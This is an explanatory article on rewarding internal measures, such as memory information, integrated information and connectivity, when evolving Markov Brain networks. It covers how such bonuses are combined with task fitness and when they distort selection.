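# Rewarding the internal properties of evolving neural networks: when it helps search and when it distorts behaviour

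## Evolving a network, and rewarding what happens inside it

Neuroevolution is a way of designing artificial neural networks by imitating natural selection. Over many generations, a computer program tests each network in a population on a task, copies the better ones more often, and changes the copies at random. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes the method as an alternative to gradient-based training, the usual way of adjusting a network's connections in small steps that reduce its error. Evolution can change the strength of the connections, their layout, or both.

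The program usually scores a network only on its task performance, or how well it does the job. Some researchers also reward an internal measure, a number computed from the network's states or wiring, such as how much information its memory holds about its surroundings or how sparse its connections are. This extra reward is an internal bonus, and the total score used for selection, including the bonus, is the network's fitness. The bonus can preserve changes that will be useful later but do not yet improve task performance. However, it also makes selection favour a higher internal measure, which nobody wanted for its own sake.

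### How a network evolves

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers in the field, explains that evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and that a computer can supply all three. A list of numbers, the genome, describes each network, and the program copies this list. Mutation, a random change to the copy, provides variation. For selection, the researcher writes a fitness function, a rule that turns a network's test results into a single number. For a legged robot, that number might be the distance it walks before it falls.

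Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, used a population of 100 genomes, which for one type of network each began as 5,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. In every generation, the program built a network from each genome, tested it, and filled the 100 places in the next generation by a lottery in which a genome's chances were proportional to its fitness. In an example from Kirkpatrick (2021), *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, a network with a fitness of 7 has a 70% chance of filling a place if the only other network has a fitness of 3. After the lottery, each number in a copied genome had a 0.5% chance of changing to a random value. The copy also had a 2% chance of losing a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers and a 5% chance of gaining a duplicate of such a stretch.

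After 10,000 generations, Marstaller and colleagues took the most successful network and traced its line of descent, the chain of ancestors leading back to the random genome at the start. Each genome has only one parent because the program does not combine genomes, so the line of descent records, mutation by mutation, how the final network evolved.

### A small brain and a falling block

Much of the research on internal bonuses uses the Markov Brain, a network of on/off nodes joined by logic gates. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with conventional networks, which have layers of nodes that all perform the same function. In a Markov Brain, each gate reads a few nodes, looks up their values in a table and writes the result into other nodes. An AND gate, for example, writes a 1 only when both of the nodes it reads hold a 1. A genome encodes the gates as a sequence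 of numbers, in which a particular pair, such as 42 followed by 213, marks the start of each gene. The numbers after the pair specify how many nodes the gate reads and writes, which nodes they are, and what its table contains. A mutation can therefore rewire a gate, change its logic, add a gate or remove one.

Some nodes are sensors, some drive the motors, and the rest are hidden nodes that can serve as memory. In each cycle, the program writes the sensor readings into the sensor nodes, all gates compute at once, and the motor nodes determine how the agent (the simulated body that the network controls) moves. According to *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019), a Markov Brain stores a node's state by repeatedly writing it back into the same node or another one. Hidden nodes don't keep their values on their own, so the network has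 memory only if it evolves gates that do this.

The standard test is a game with falling blocks. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) describes a version in which the world is 16 units wide and 32 high, and its left and right edges join. An agent six units wide slides along the bottom. It has two sensors at each end and a blind spot of two units in between, and each sensor detects only whether something is directly above it. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at every step. The agent should catch blocks two units wide, by being under any part of them when they land, and avoid blocks four units wide. Every network is tested on all 64 combinations of two block sizes, two directions and 16 starting positions.

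Kirkpatrick sets fitness without a bonus at 1.1^(C − I), where C is the number of correct decisions and I the number of incorrect ones. One more correct decision also means one fewer incorrect one, so it multiplies fitness by 1.1², or 1.21. A network that gets one more block right than another therefore receives 21% more copies on average.

A single sensor reading leaves out much of what the agent needs. If the four sensors are written from left to right, with 1 for a block overhead, 0110 can only come from a large block that spans the blind spot, and 0100 and 0010 can only come from a small one. Marstaller and colleagues found the other five possible readings ambiguous. A single reading also doesn't show which way the block is moving. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) used a simpler agent with two sensors in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, and they point out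 that inferring direction takes readings from at least two time steps. For example, if the four-sensor agent reads 0100 and stays still, a block moving left makes the next reading 1100. A block moving right slides into the blind spot and makes the next reading 0000, the same as when there is no block above the agent.

Marstaller and colleagues state, without showing the data, that only an agent with memory can solve the task. A short argument supports this. An agent without memory must respond to the reading 0000 in the same way every time. If it moves right, it never catches a small block that starts out of view and falls to the right, because the distance between them stays the same. Moving left fails in the same way for blocks that fall to the left. The only other response is to stand still, but then the agent cannot always avoid large blocks. Once a large block has passed out of view,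 the reading is 0000 again, and the agent stands still while the block wraps around the edge of the world and passes over it again. For some starting positions, the block will be overhead at the last step.

### Where the search stalls

Evolution often fails at this block-catching task. Only 18 of 200 populations of Markov Brains produced a perfect network in the experiments of Marstaller and colleagues, which used a world of 20 by 20 units and therefore 80 starting conditions. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, put this share at about 10% and add that the other populations usually got stuck at around 80% of maximal fitness. The success rate depends on the set-up. In the 2018 experiments, which used 64 starting conditions, a taller world and a gentler fitness function, 154 of 400 populations reached a perfect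 score.

Biologists picture the difficulty as a fitness landscape, a map where each point is a possible genome and the height of the ground is its fitness. A mutation is a step to a nearby point, and selection favours steps uphill. These steps are enough to reach the top of a single smooth hill. But a rugged landscape has many peaks, and a population that climbs a low one, called a local peak, is stuck because every nearby genome is worse and the way to a higher peak leads down through a valley. A block-catcher that gets four blocks in five right may be on a local peak.

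Flat regions of the fitness landscape cause a different problem. Suppose a mutation creates a gate that stores, in a hidden node, the side on which the block last appeared. If no other gate passes that node's value on to the motors, the agent behaves exactly as before. Without a bonus, the mutation is neutral. It doesn't change fitness, so chance alone decides whether it survives. If all 100 genomes in a population are equally fit, each has a one-in-100 chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population, so the new gate disappears 99 times out of 100. A later mutation could connect the gate to the motors, but the gate has usually disappeared by then.

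To remedy this, researchers can keep the population diverse, split it into islands that evolve separately, or use novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new. According to *Neuroevolution Arena*, novelty search helps where the explicit objective is deceptive. Schossau and colleagues object that diversity and novelty can take a lot of computation, and that redesigning the fitness function has to start over for each problem. They propose rewarding features that working brains tend to have whatever the task. If the gate that stores the block's position raises a measure of such a feature, it is no longer neutral. Selection then keeps it in the population for longer, perhaps long enough for another mutation to put it to use.

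### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding the inside

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, extra reward that guides learning towards a distant goal is called reward shaping. An internal bonus does a similar job in evolution, but most reward shaping is based on behaviour. For example, a designer could give the block-catcher partial credit for ending up close to a small block that it failed to catch, and could score this just by watching the game. To award an internal bonus, the researcher has to examine the network's hidden nodes or wiring, and the bonus can go to a network whose behaviour has not improved.

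Kirkpatrick uses the idea of exaptation to justify rewarding something that does not yet help. Exaptation is the biological term for a structure evolving for one purpose and later serving another. According to a leading theory, for example, feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds fly. An internal model of the environment (where the block is, which way it is heading) could likewise evolve because the bonus rewards it, then become useful for the task. The argument assumes that the task will eventually need what the bonus rewards.

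Several of the internal measures are amounts of information, and they rest on two quantities. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, explain the idea with a coin. A fair toss has two equally likely outcomes, which makes 1 bit. The hidden face of the coin has 1 bit of entropy as well. But only two combinations of the faces ever occur, heads above tails and tails above heads, so the entropy of both faces together is also 1 bit. Mutual information is the overlap:

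I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

For the two faces of a coin, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, because anyone who sees the upper face knows the lower one. Two separate coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so they share no information.

To apply this to a Markov Brain, researchers run it through the task, record the states of its nodes and of the world at every step, and use the frequencies as probabilities. The size of the block and the state of the memory can then take the place of the coin's two faces. R, the measure used in much of the work on internal bonuses, is calculated this way. It is the information that a network's memory holds about its environment beyond what its sensors currently show.

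Such measures detect differences that task scores don't show. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov Brains to repeat bits they had received between one and eight steps earlier, and 100 of 250 runs ended in a perfect score. In some of the perfect brains, a single memory node predicted each output. In another, one output depended on a pair of nodes, neither of which carried any information about it alone, so measuring one node at a time would have missed that memory.

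### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, describes this risk. It usually refers to human institutions, but Lehman and colleagues found the same pattern throughout digital evolution. One of their best-known cases dates from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of blocks and small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he defined fitness as their average speed over the ground in a life of ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them high speed without having to coordinate any limbs. Some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each body settle before scoring began.

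Speed is a reasonable sign of walking until evolution selects for it. Then anything else that produces speed, such as falling over, counts just as much. Selecting for an internal measure could go wrong in the same way, and the problem would be harder to spot because useless information in a memory is less visible than a fall. Schossau and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might hold information about an approaching threat and not respond to it. A bonus for R would still reward that agent. So one has to ask whether an internal bonus builds abilities that the task needs or only raises the score on the measure.

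## What the internal measures measure

Rewarding an internal measure can help only if the measure responds to something the task needs, and the measures respond to very different things. R and smearedness compare a network's memory with the world outside it. Integrated information and predictive information describe how the network's states change over time. The rest depend only on the network's wiring or the length of its genome. All of them can be high in a network that performs its task badly, though for different reasons.

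### Knowledge that the sensors do not supply

Marstaller and colleagues designed R to separate remembering from seeing, and they explain the difference with a digital camera. The state of the camera's chip matches the scene in front of it, so the mutual information between the two is high. But the camera has learned nothing that will affect what it does later. An agent that only passes its sensor readings on to its motors is no different. R therefore leaves out whatever the sensors currently show:

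R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

Here E is the state of the environment, M the state of the memory and S the state of the sensors. H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for someone who knows the sensor readings. H(E|S,M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the state of the memory. R is the difference between the two, in bits.

Suppose that the only relevant fact about the environment is the block's direction, that left and right are equally likely, and that the sensors show nothing. Someone who knows only the sensor readings then has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that one memory node holds the right direction 90% of the time, whichever way the block is moving. For someone who reads the node, the remaining uncertainty is

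H(E|S,M) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits,

so R is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits.

Suppose this agent's task is to move the same way as the block. If the motors copy the memory node, the agent is right 90% of the time. If a mutation cuts the motors off from the node, so that the agent always moves left, it is right half the time, which is no better than chance. R is still 0.53 bits, because the mutation hasn't changed the environment, the sensors or the memory. Marstaller and colleagues count the motor nodes as part of M, but motors that always do the same thing add no information.

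R is also the same for a node that is wrong 90% of the time as for one that is right 90% of the time. The two are equally informative, since a single extra gate could invert the wrong node's output. R measures how much information a suitable decoder could extract from the memory, whether or not the network contains such a decoder.

Excluding the information in the sensors can lower or raise R. If a sensor shows the block's direction, R is zero however well the memory stores that direction. But suppose a sensor flickers at random and a memory node stores whether the sensor's current reading matches the block's direction. Neither is informative alone, but together they reveal the direction, so R is 1 bit. Schossau and colleagues write R as I(E;M) − I(E;M;S), where the second term is the information common to all three variables, and they note that this term can be negative. In the flickering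 example, it is −1 bit.

Kirkpatrick estimates R from the states that occur during an agent's life, which are only some of the possible states. Eight hidden nodes have 256 possible states. With eight sensor readings and eight states of the world, these make 16,384 combinations, and an agent that plays all 64 block games of 32 steps passes through at most 2,048 of them. If the agent plays only some of the games, or if its gates act partly at random, the estimate tends to be too high, because a combination that occurs only once looks like a perfect match. The program must also repeat the calculation for every network in every generation. Schossau and colleagues warn that this becomes a significant burden as brains get larger or lives longer.

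### The experimenter's list

Experimenters have to choose what E contains before they can compute R. In the 20 by 20 version of the block game, Marstaller and colleagues count 1,600 states of the world (80 starting conditions times 20 time steps). They reduce these to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right of the agent, whether it is large or small, and whether it is moving left or right. The first feature can't add to R if all the readings come from the same moment, because the sensors already show it. Kirkpatrick uses only the other three. Marstaller and colleagues admit that their list reveals their own bias about what is salient and certainly underestimates how much an agent could discover.

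Changing the list can change R a lot. If the list leaves out the block's direction, the memory node in the example above no longer counts, and R drops from 0.53 bits to zero. If the blocks had colours that made no difference to the task and the list included colour, a network could gain up to 1 bit of R by remembering it. So a bonus for R rewards networks for remembering the facts that the experimenter thinks are worth remembering.

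Sometimes the list of world features contains the solution to the task. Kirkpatrick also uses a task in which a network receives two numbers, one after the other, and must report which is larger. The listed features are the two numbers and whether the first is larger than the second. This last feature is the answer, so a bonus for R rewards a network for holding the answer in memory even before it can report it. The task score also depends on the answer, but only through the network's output. If evolution then goes faster, part of the speedup comes from the experimenter's decision to include the answer in the list.

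R has no meaning in tasks that have no outside world for a network's memory to match. For example, Schossau and colleagues also evolved networks to produce random-looking sequences of zeros and ones.

### How the knowledge is spread

R treats the memory as a whole. Smearedness, which Hintze and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes how the same knowledge is distributed. Kirkpatrick computes it from a table with a row for each hidden node and a column for each feature of the world. The entry for node i and feature j is

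Mᵢⱼ = I(Bᵢ;Eⱼ|S),

which is R for that one node and that one feature. For each feature, the program then takes every pair of nodes, picks the smaller of their two entries, and adds up the results:

S_c = Σ min(Mⱼᵢ, Mₖᵢ), summed over all features i and all pairs of nodes j, k.

If one node holds the direction and another holds the size, no two nodes carry information about the same feature, and S_c is zero. If two nodes each carry half a bit about the direction, S_c is 0.5. A second version, S_n, swaps the roles of nodes and features. For each node, it adds up the smaller entries for pairs of features, so it is high when single nodes mix several features. Kirkpatrick mostly uses S_n, reasoning that the two versions broadly correlate.

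Smearedness is hard to interpret as a sign of quality. If eight nodes each hold a perfect copy of the block's direction, they form 28 pairs, so S_c is 28, although the network holds only 1 bit of information about the world. Both versions also miss information that only a combination of nodes carries, because each entry concerns a single node. One of the perfect brains that Bohm and colleagues evolved held information in this way.

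### Integrated information

Φ, or integrated information, doesn't refer to the outside world at all. It measures how far the parts of a network depend on one another as the network goes from one step to the next. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, start with the state of all the nodes, X(t), and ask how well someone could infer it from the state one step later. They then divide the network into parts and ask the same question for each part separately. The difference is the effective information across that division:

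EI = Σ H(part at t | same part at t+1) − H(X(t) | X(t+1)).

If the parts run independently, looking at them one by one loses no information and the difference is zero. Edlund and colleagues compare all possible divisions of the network and choose the one with the least effective information after correcting for the size of the parts. Φ is the effective information for that division. Without the correction, the chosen division would almost always split off a single node. A single unconnected node makes Φ zero, because splitting it off loses no information, so they also search for the main complex, the group of nodes with the highest Φ. In their example network of seven AND gates, Φ is 0.269 bits for the whole network and 1.327 bits for a main complex of five nodes.

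This search soon becomes impossible. Three nodes allow five divisions, ten allow 115,975 and 16 allow about ten billion. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, the number is about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷. Schossau and colleagues avoid the search by using only one division, in which every node is a part of its own:

Φ_atomic = Σ H(Xᵢ(t) | Xᵢ(t+1)) − H(X(t) | X(t+1)), summed over all nodes i.

They call this a very good approximation, while Edlund and colleagues describe it as neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, state that it can never be smaller than Φ. The last claim is right, because dividing a part further can only increase the uncertainty that remains when the parts are considered separately. The approximation can still be much higher than Φ.

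A network of two nodes shows what the formula rewards. Let each node start with a random bit, and let the nodes swap bits at every step, so that all four joint states are equally likely. The next state of the first node is the current state of the second, which is independent of the first, so a person who sees only the first node's next state learns nothing about its current one. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the second node adds another. Someone who sees both next states can work out both current states exactly. Therefore

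Φ_atomic = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits.

Two on/off nodes that only swap states have an approximate integrated information (Φ) of 2 bits, the most two such nodes can have. The full Φ is also 2 bits, because a two-node network can be split in only one way, so the approximation doesn't explain the high value. If each node copies its own bit instead, the pair stores two bits perfectly, which is useful in a task that needs memory, but Φ is zero because each node's past state follows from its own next state.

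The approximation adds further problems in larger networks. Adding an unconnected swapping pair to a block-catcher raises Φ_atomic by 2 bits, even though the full Φ of the enlarged network is zero. The formula also counts correlation between nodes at a single moment. If two nodes receive the same fresh random bit at every step, they carry no information forward in time, yet Φ_atomic is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

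### The dispute over simple networks

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed Φ as a measure of consciousness in his integrated information theory. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. His example treats a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at a series of points. Every output depends on every input, so the system cannot be divided into independent parts. He shows that Φ equals half of the system's information content, and that with about 10¹⁴ numbers it would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. CD and DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors, and Aaronson considers it neither intelligent nor conscious.

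He also found a flaw in the correction for the size of the parts. In the first version of his example, every way of cutting the system in two gave the same corrected score, so the definition didn't determine which cut to use and Φ had no definite value. He removed the tie by duplicating half of the outputs, which made the system less integrated in any ordinary sense but gave it a large, well-defined Φ.

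*Giulio Tononi and Me*, by Aaronson, reports Tononi's reply that a large network of XOR gates (gates that output 1 when their two inputs differ) would indeed be conscious, even if the gates formed only a flat square grid. In such a grid, Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, while in a single line of gates it stays tiny. Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test, since people once found it obvious that the Sun orbits the Earth. He thought a theory should instead explain established facts, such as that people remain conscious without a cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons but few connections between its modules. Aaronson answered that confidence that the cerebellum is unconscious rests on the same kind of judgement as confidence that the grid is, so Tononi can't rely on one and dismiss the other.

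The dispute over consciousness doesn't matter for evolving networks, because both sides agree that a system can have a large Φ without doing anything clever. *Of maps and grids*, a later defence of the theory by Grasso, Haun and Tononi, compares a grid-like network that has sideways connections with a map-like network that has none. The two are equivalent in what they represent and how they act. They differ only in their internal cause-and-effect structure, which Grasso and colleagues argue is what matters for experience. Selection on Φ might therefore strongly favour one of these networks, even though selection on task performance could not distinguish between them.

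### Predictive information

Predictive information requires only the sensors and motors. Schossau and colleagues use two versions:

PI_ss = I(S(t);S(t+1)) and PI_sa = I(S(t);A(t+1)),

where A is the state of the motors. The sensor-to-sensor version is high when an agent's readings vary but follow a predictable course, as they do when it moves steadily past an object. The sensor-to-motor version is high when its actions follow from what it has just sensed. Both are cheap to compute because they ignore the hidden nodes, and with two on/off motors the sensor-to-motor version cannot exceed 2 bits.

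Neither sensor-to-sensor nor sensor-to-motor information depends on whether the behaviour is good. An agent that steps back and forth under the edge of a stationary object, so that one sensor alternates between on and off, gets 1 bit of sensor-to-sensor information. A motor that always copies a sensor whose state is random gets 1 bit of sensor-to-motor information, and so does a motor that always does the opposite, although at most one of them can be right.

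The sensor-to-motor version also has a problem in tasks that need memory. Edlund and colleagues consider an agent that navigates entirely from memory. Any match between its current readings and its next action would be a coincidence, so the measure could be close to zero even if the agent navigates excellently. They contrast this with a dreaming brain, whose predictive information is zero because its sensors and motors are inactive, but whose Φ could still be high. In the block game, an agent that learns to act on what it saw earlier may therefore lose sensor-to-motor information as it improves.

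### Wiring and genome length

The remaining measures are calculated from a diagram of the network's nodes and connections, without running the network. They don't depend on what its gates compute, so replacing an AND gate with one that always writes 0 leaves all of them unchanged.

Graph diameter is the length of the longest of all the shortest paths between pairs of nodes. If the shortest path between the two most distant nodes has five connections, the diameter is 5. Schossau and colleagues reason that information takes longer to cross a network with a large diameter, so it stays inside for longer and extends short-term memory. A chain of nodes that only pass a bit along also has a large diameter, but the delay it creates is useful only if the bit arrives when and where the agent needs it.

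Connection density, which Schossau and colleagues call the Gamma Index, is the number of existing connections divided by the number of possible ones. Several connections between the same two nodes count as one. Sparseness is 1 minus the density. For example, 16 nodes allow 256 connections if nodes may connect to themselves, so a network with 32 connections has a density of 0.125 and a sparseness of 0.875. Sparseness may be worth rewarding because connections in real brains use resources, and density because a network with more connections can combine more information. Rewarding one penalises the other, and a network with no connections has the maximum sparseness of 1.

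Genome length is the crudest measure. Schossau and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the size of the largest brain a genome could encode, and they let genomes vary between 2,000 and 20,000 numbers. A longer genome has room for more gates, so rewarding length makes space for new genes before a chance duplication does, but the extra numbers may encode nothing. Counting gates would also have problems, because gates differ in size and a duplicated gene adds a gate that usually changes nothing.

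Modularity, or Q, measures whether connections fall within groups of nodes more often than chance would produce. For a network whose connections have no direction, the standard formula is

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²], summed over all groups,

where m is the number of connections in the network, L is the number inside a group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share to expect if the same nodes connected at random. Take two triangles joined by one connection. The network has seven connections, each triangle contains three, and each has seven connection ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Researchers usually don't know the groups in advance and look for the grouping that gives the highest Q. Checking every grouping takes too long in large networks, so programs use shortcuts.

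If a mutation removes the connection between the triangles, Q rises to 0.5. The change may help if the triangles do separate jobs, but it harms the network if the connection carried sensory information from one half to the half that controls the motors. Q also tends to conflict with Φ. Albantakis and colleagues point out that very modular networks have little or no integrated information, so high Q and high Φ can't both be general signs of a good brain.

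### What happens without a bonus

Some of these measures rise when networks evolve for task performance alone, which is one reason to think they could be useful. Three studies, all co-authored by Tononi, tested this for Φ.

Edlund and colleagues evolved networks to cross a maze made of parallel walls, each with one door in a random place. While an agent stands in a doorway, a sensor indicates whether the next door is to the agent's right. The signal disappears when the agent steps out, so the network has to store it until the agent reaches the next wall. The networks had six sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. They ran 64 populations of 300 for 50,000 generations and compared the networks near the end of each line of descent. The best one reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a network designed by hand.

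Rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the networks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation with task performance was 0.94 for the Φ of the main complex, 0.78 for Φ_atomic and 0.63 for sensor-to-motor information. It was only 0.34 for the total information that the network carried from one step to the next, so the amount of processing alone doesn't explain the result. However, the networks fell into two fairly distinct groups. Those that scored above 70% all used the door signal, which takes at least 1 bit of memory, and most of the others did not. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect only whether a network had a working memory.

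Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 populations over 60,000 generations and replaced the maze every 100 generations. Like Edlund and colleagues, they compared final networks across populations, and they found a correlation of 0.79 between Φ and task performance. Within individual lines of descent, the correlations averaged 0.69 but varied widely. When they plotted Φ against performance, they found a minimum Φ at every level of performance, and this minimum rose as performance improved. They found no matching upper limit, and networks with the same score could have far more Φ than the minimum without any effect on performance. The extra Φ also carried no penalty in this simulation, whereas an animal has to feed its neurons. A near-optimal network designed by hand had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its score.

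After 45,000 generations of normal evolution in 64 populations, the best score was 91% and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. The researchers then switched selection off by choosing parents at random for another 1,000 generations, and these figures fell to 0.03% and 0.12 bits. So selection for the task had been sustaining Φ.

Albantakis and colleagues returned to falling blocks, with agents that had two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden nodes. They used a newer version of Φ based on what the nodes cause rather than how their states correlate, so its values aren't comparable with those from the maze task. They designed four tasks with different demands on memory and followed 50 lines of descent in each for 60,000 generations.

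| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Perfect networks at the end | Average correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 of 50 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 of 50 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | none | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | none | 0.50 |

In Task 1, a single reading can reveal a large block, and a network needs memory only to work out the block's direction. Seven of the 13 perfect networks had a Φ of zero. They stored what they needed in two nodes that fed back only into themselves, like the self-copying pair described above. In one line of descent, the network lost integration around generation 13,800 and its score jumped. Task 4 requires combining readings from at least three earlier steps. All eight networks that scored above 90% on it had a Φ above zero, and the best network without integration reached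 89.8%. The limit of four hidden nodes probably contributes to this, because a network with more nodes could store several readings separately and have less need to combine them.

### Why the correlation is not enough

In all three studies, selection acted only on task performance. The networks that did well had evolved memory and ways of using it, and their Φ rose as a by-product. The studies therefore don't show whether selecting for Φ would improve task performance. The experiment in which Joshi and colleagues switched selection off doesn't show this either. Task performance and Φ collapsed together because random mutations were destroying the whole network, so the collapse can't show that one depended on the other.

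A rising minimum is a better reason than a correlation to reward Φ, but only in networks below that minimum. If no network can score 90% without a certain amount of Φ, a network with less must gain some to get there, and a bonus might help it do so. Above the minimum, the bonus rewards Φ that the task doesn't need. The minimum also differs between tasks. In Task 1 of Albantakis and colleagues, it was zero even for a perfect score, so a bonus for Φ would have favoured some perfect networks over others for no benefit.

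Selection on the measure can also produce networks unlike any in these studies. The networks in the maze got their Φ by connecting sensors, memory and motors, because that was how they found the doors. A bonus for Φ would reward any other source of it equally. Two nodes that swap random bits have a Φ of 2 bits, more than the 1.68 bits of the near-optimal maze network, and they need only two copying gates and a supply of random bits. Nothing selected for such a circuit in these studies, so a correlation among their networks can't predict how often it would appear under a bonus.

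Schossau and colleagues even argue that a good measure should not predict task performance too well. If it did, adding it to fitness would give selection no information beyond the task score. By this reasoning, the correlation of 0.94 in the maze is not a reason to reward the measure. A useful measure would rise early, in networks whose scores have not yet improved, and those networks would be more likely than others to improve later. Comparing the final networks of separate populations can't show whether a measure does this.

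## How the bonus is added to fitness, and what theory says about it

A tiny bonus has little effect even if the measure is well chosen, and a large bonus for a poor measure can outweigh task performance. How much the bonus affects selection depends on how the program combines it with task performance. The program can multiply the two, add them, compare networks on both at once, reward closeness to a target value, or use the measure only to sort networks into groups.

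### Multiplying

Schossau and colleagues multiply. If C is the number of correct decisions in 80 block games, K the internal measure and K_max the highest value that K could have in theory, their fitness function is

W = 1.1^C × (1 + K/K_max).

The bracket is 1 for a network with none of the measured property and 2 for a network with the maximum, so the bonus can at most double fitness. The general formula allows several measures, each with its own bracket, but the experiments used one at a time. Two measures together could multiply fitness by up to 4.

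The 1 inside the bracket protects networks that lack the property. If the program multiplied by K/K_max alone, a network with a K of zero would leave no offspring, however well it performed. The seven networks that performed perfectly without any Φ in Albantakis and colleagues' simplest task would have died out. Doubling K would also double fitness, whether K rose from 0.01 to 0.02 or from half the maximum to the maximum.

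Kirkpatrick's task score for the 64 block games is 1.1^(C − I), where I is the number of incorrect decisions. With the same kind of bracket for R, fitness is

W = 1.1^(C − I) × (1 + R/R_max).

Each corrected decision multiplies W by 1.21, and a full bonus multiplies it by 2. A network with the maximum R therefore has a higher fitness than a network with no R that gets three more of the 64 decisions right (1.21³ = 1.77), but a lower fitness than one that gets four more right (1.21⁴ = 2.14). In the version with 80 games, each corrected decision multiplies fitness by only 1.1, so a full bonus outweighs seven corrected decisions (1.1⁷ = 1.95) but not eight (1.1⁸ = 2.14).

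Real bonuses are smaller than this. With three yes-or-no features of the world, R cannot exceed 3 bits, and no agent can hold all 3 bits throughout a game, because it cannot know a block's size before a sensor detects it. A network that holds 1 bit has a bracket of 4/3, which is worth between one and two corrected decisions. Each further bit raises fitness by a smaller proportion. The third would multiply it by 2 ÷ (5/3), or 1.2, which is slightly less than one corrected decision.

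The choice of K_max also affects the strength of the bonus. Suppose that all the networks in a population have a sparseness between 0.7 and 0.9, with a theoretical maximum of 1. The bracketed term then lies between 1.7 and 1.9, so the sparsest network has an advantage of only 12% over the densest. A measure that ranges from zero to its maximum in the same population would give an advantage of 100%. The same formula can therefore give two measures bonuses of very different strength, which complicates comparisons between them.

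The effect of the bonus also depends on how the program picks parents. Kirkpatrick contrasts the lottery described earlier with tournament selection, in which the program draws a few networks at random and copies the fittest. Only the networks' fitness ranking matters in a tournament, so a bonus of 0.1% decides between two otherwise equally fit networks as surely as a bonus of 100%.

In the lottery, the size of the bonus matters a great deal. Suppose one mutation creates a memory gate in a population of 100 equally fit networks without any R. With no bonus, the gate has a 1% chance of spreading to the whole population. A 1% bonus raises that chance to about 2.3%. If the gate adds 1 bit of R and so multiplies fitness by 4/3, the chance is about 45%, as long as later mutations leave the gate intact.

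### Adding

A program can also add the bonus to the task score, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses:

W = 1.1^(C − I) + λ × R/R_max.

With an exponential task score, the effect of an added bonus depends heavily on how good the network already is. The table compares a full multiplied bonus with a full added bonus when λ is 1.

| Correct decisions out of 64 | Task score 1.1^(C − I) | Effect of the multiplied bonus on fitness | Effect of the added bonus on fitness |
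|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.047 | × 2 | × 22 |
| 32 | 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| 51 | 37.4 | × 2 | × 1.027 |
| 64 | 446 | × 2 | × 1.002 |

The added bonus dominates selection among the worst networks but has almost no effect among good ones. At 51 correct decisions, about where many populations stall, a full bonus adds less than 3% to fitness. A larger λ would help at that stage but would make the task nearly irrelevant at the start. Schossau and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to add predictive information linearly, but they chose multiplication because it emphasises the effects of both beneficial and harmful mutations.

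Adding the bonus is riskier when the measure has no upper limit, or a very high one. Suppose fitness is the number of correct decisions plus three times smearedness, C + 3S_c. The eight perfect copies of the block's direction in the earlier example have an S_c of 28, so they would add 84 points. A network with these copies that gets all 64 decisions wrong would beat one with no smearedness that gets them all right by 20 points. This cannot happen with the multiplied bonus, because no value of the measure outweighs four decisions.

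### Comparing networks on both scores

Pareto selection needs no exchange rate. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both task performance and the internal measure, and better on at least one. The program discards a network only if another dominates it. A network with 60 correct decisions and an R of 0.5 bits and one with 55 correct decisions and an R of 1.2 bits can both stay. The program discards a third network with 55 correct decisions and an R of 0.4 bits, since both of the others dominate it.

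Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, analyse a simple algorithm of this kind:

1. Start with one random candidate.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random and mutate a copy of it.
3. Discard the copy if a stored candidate dominates it.
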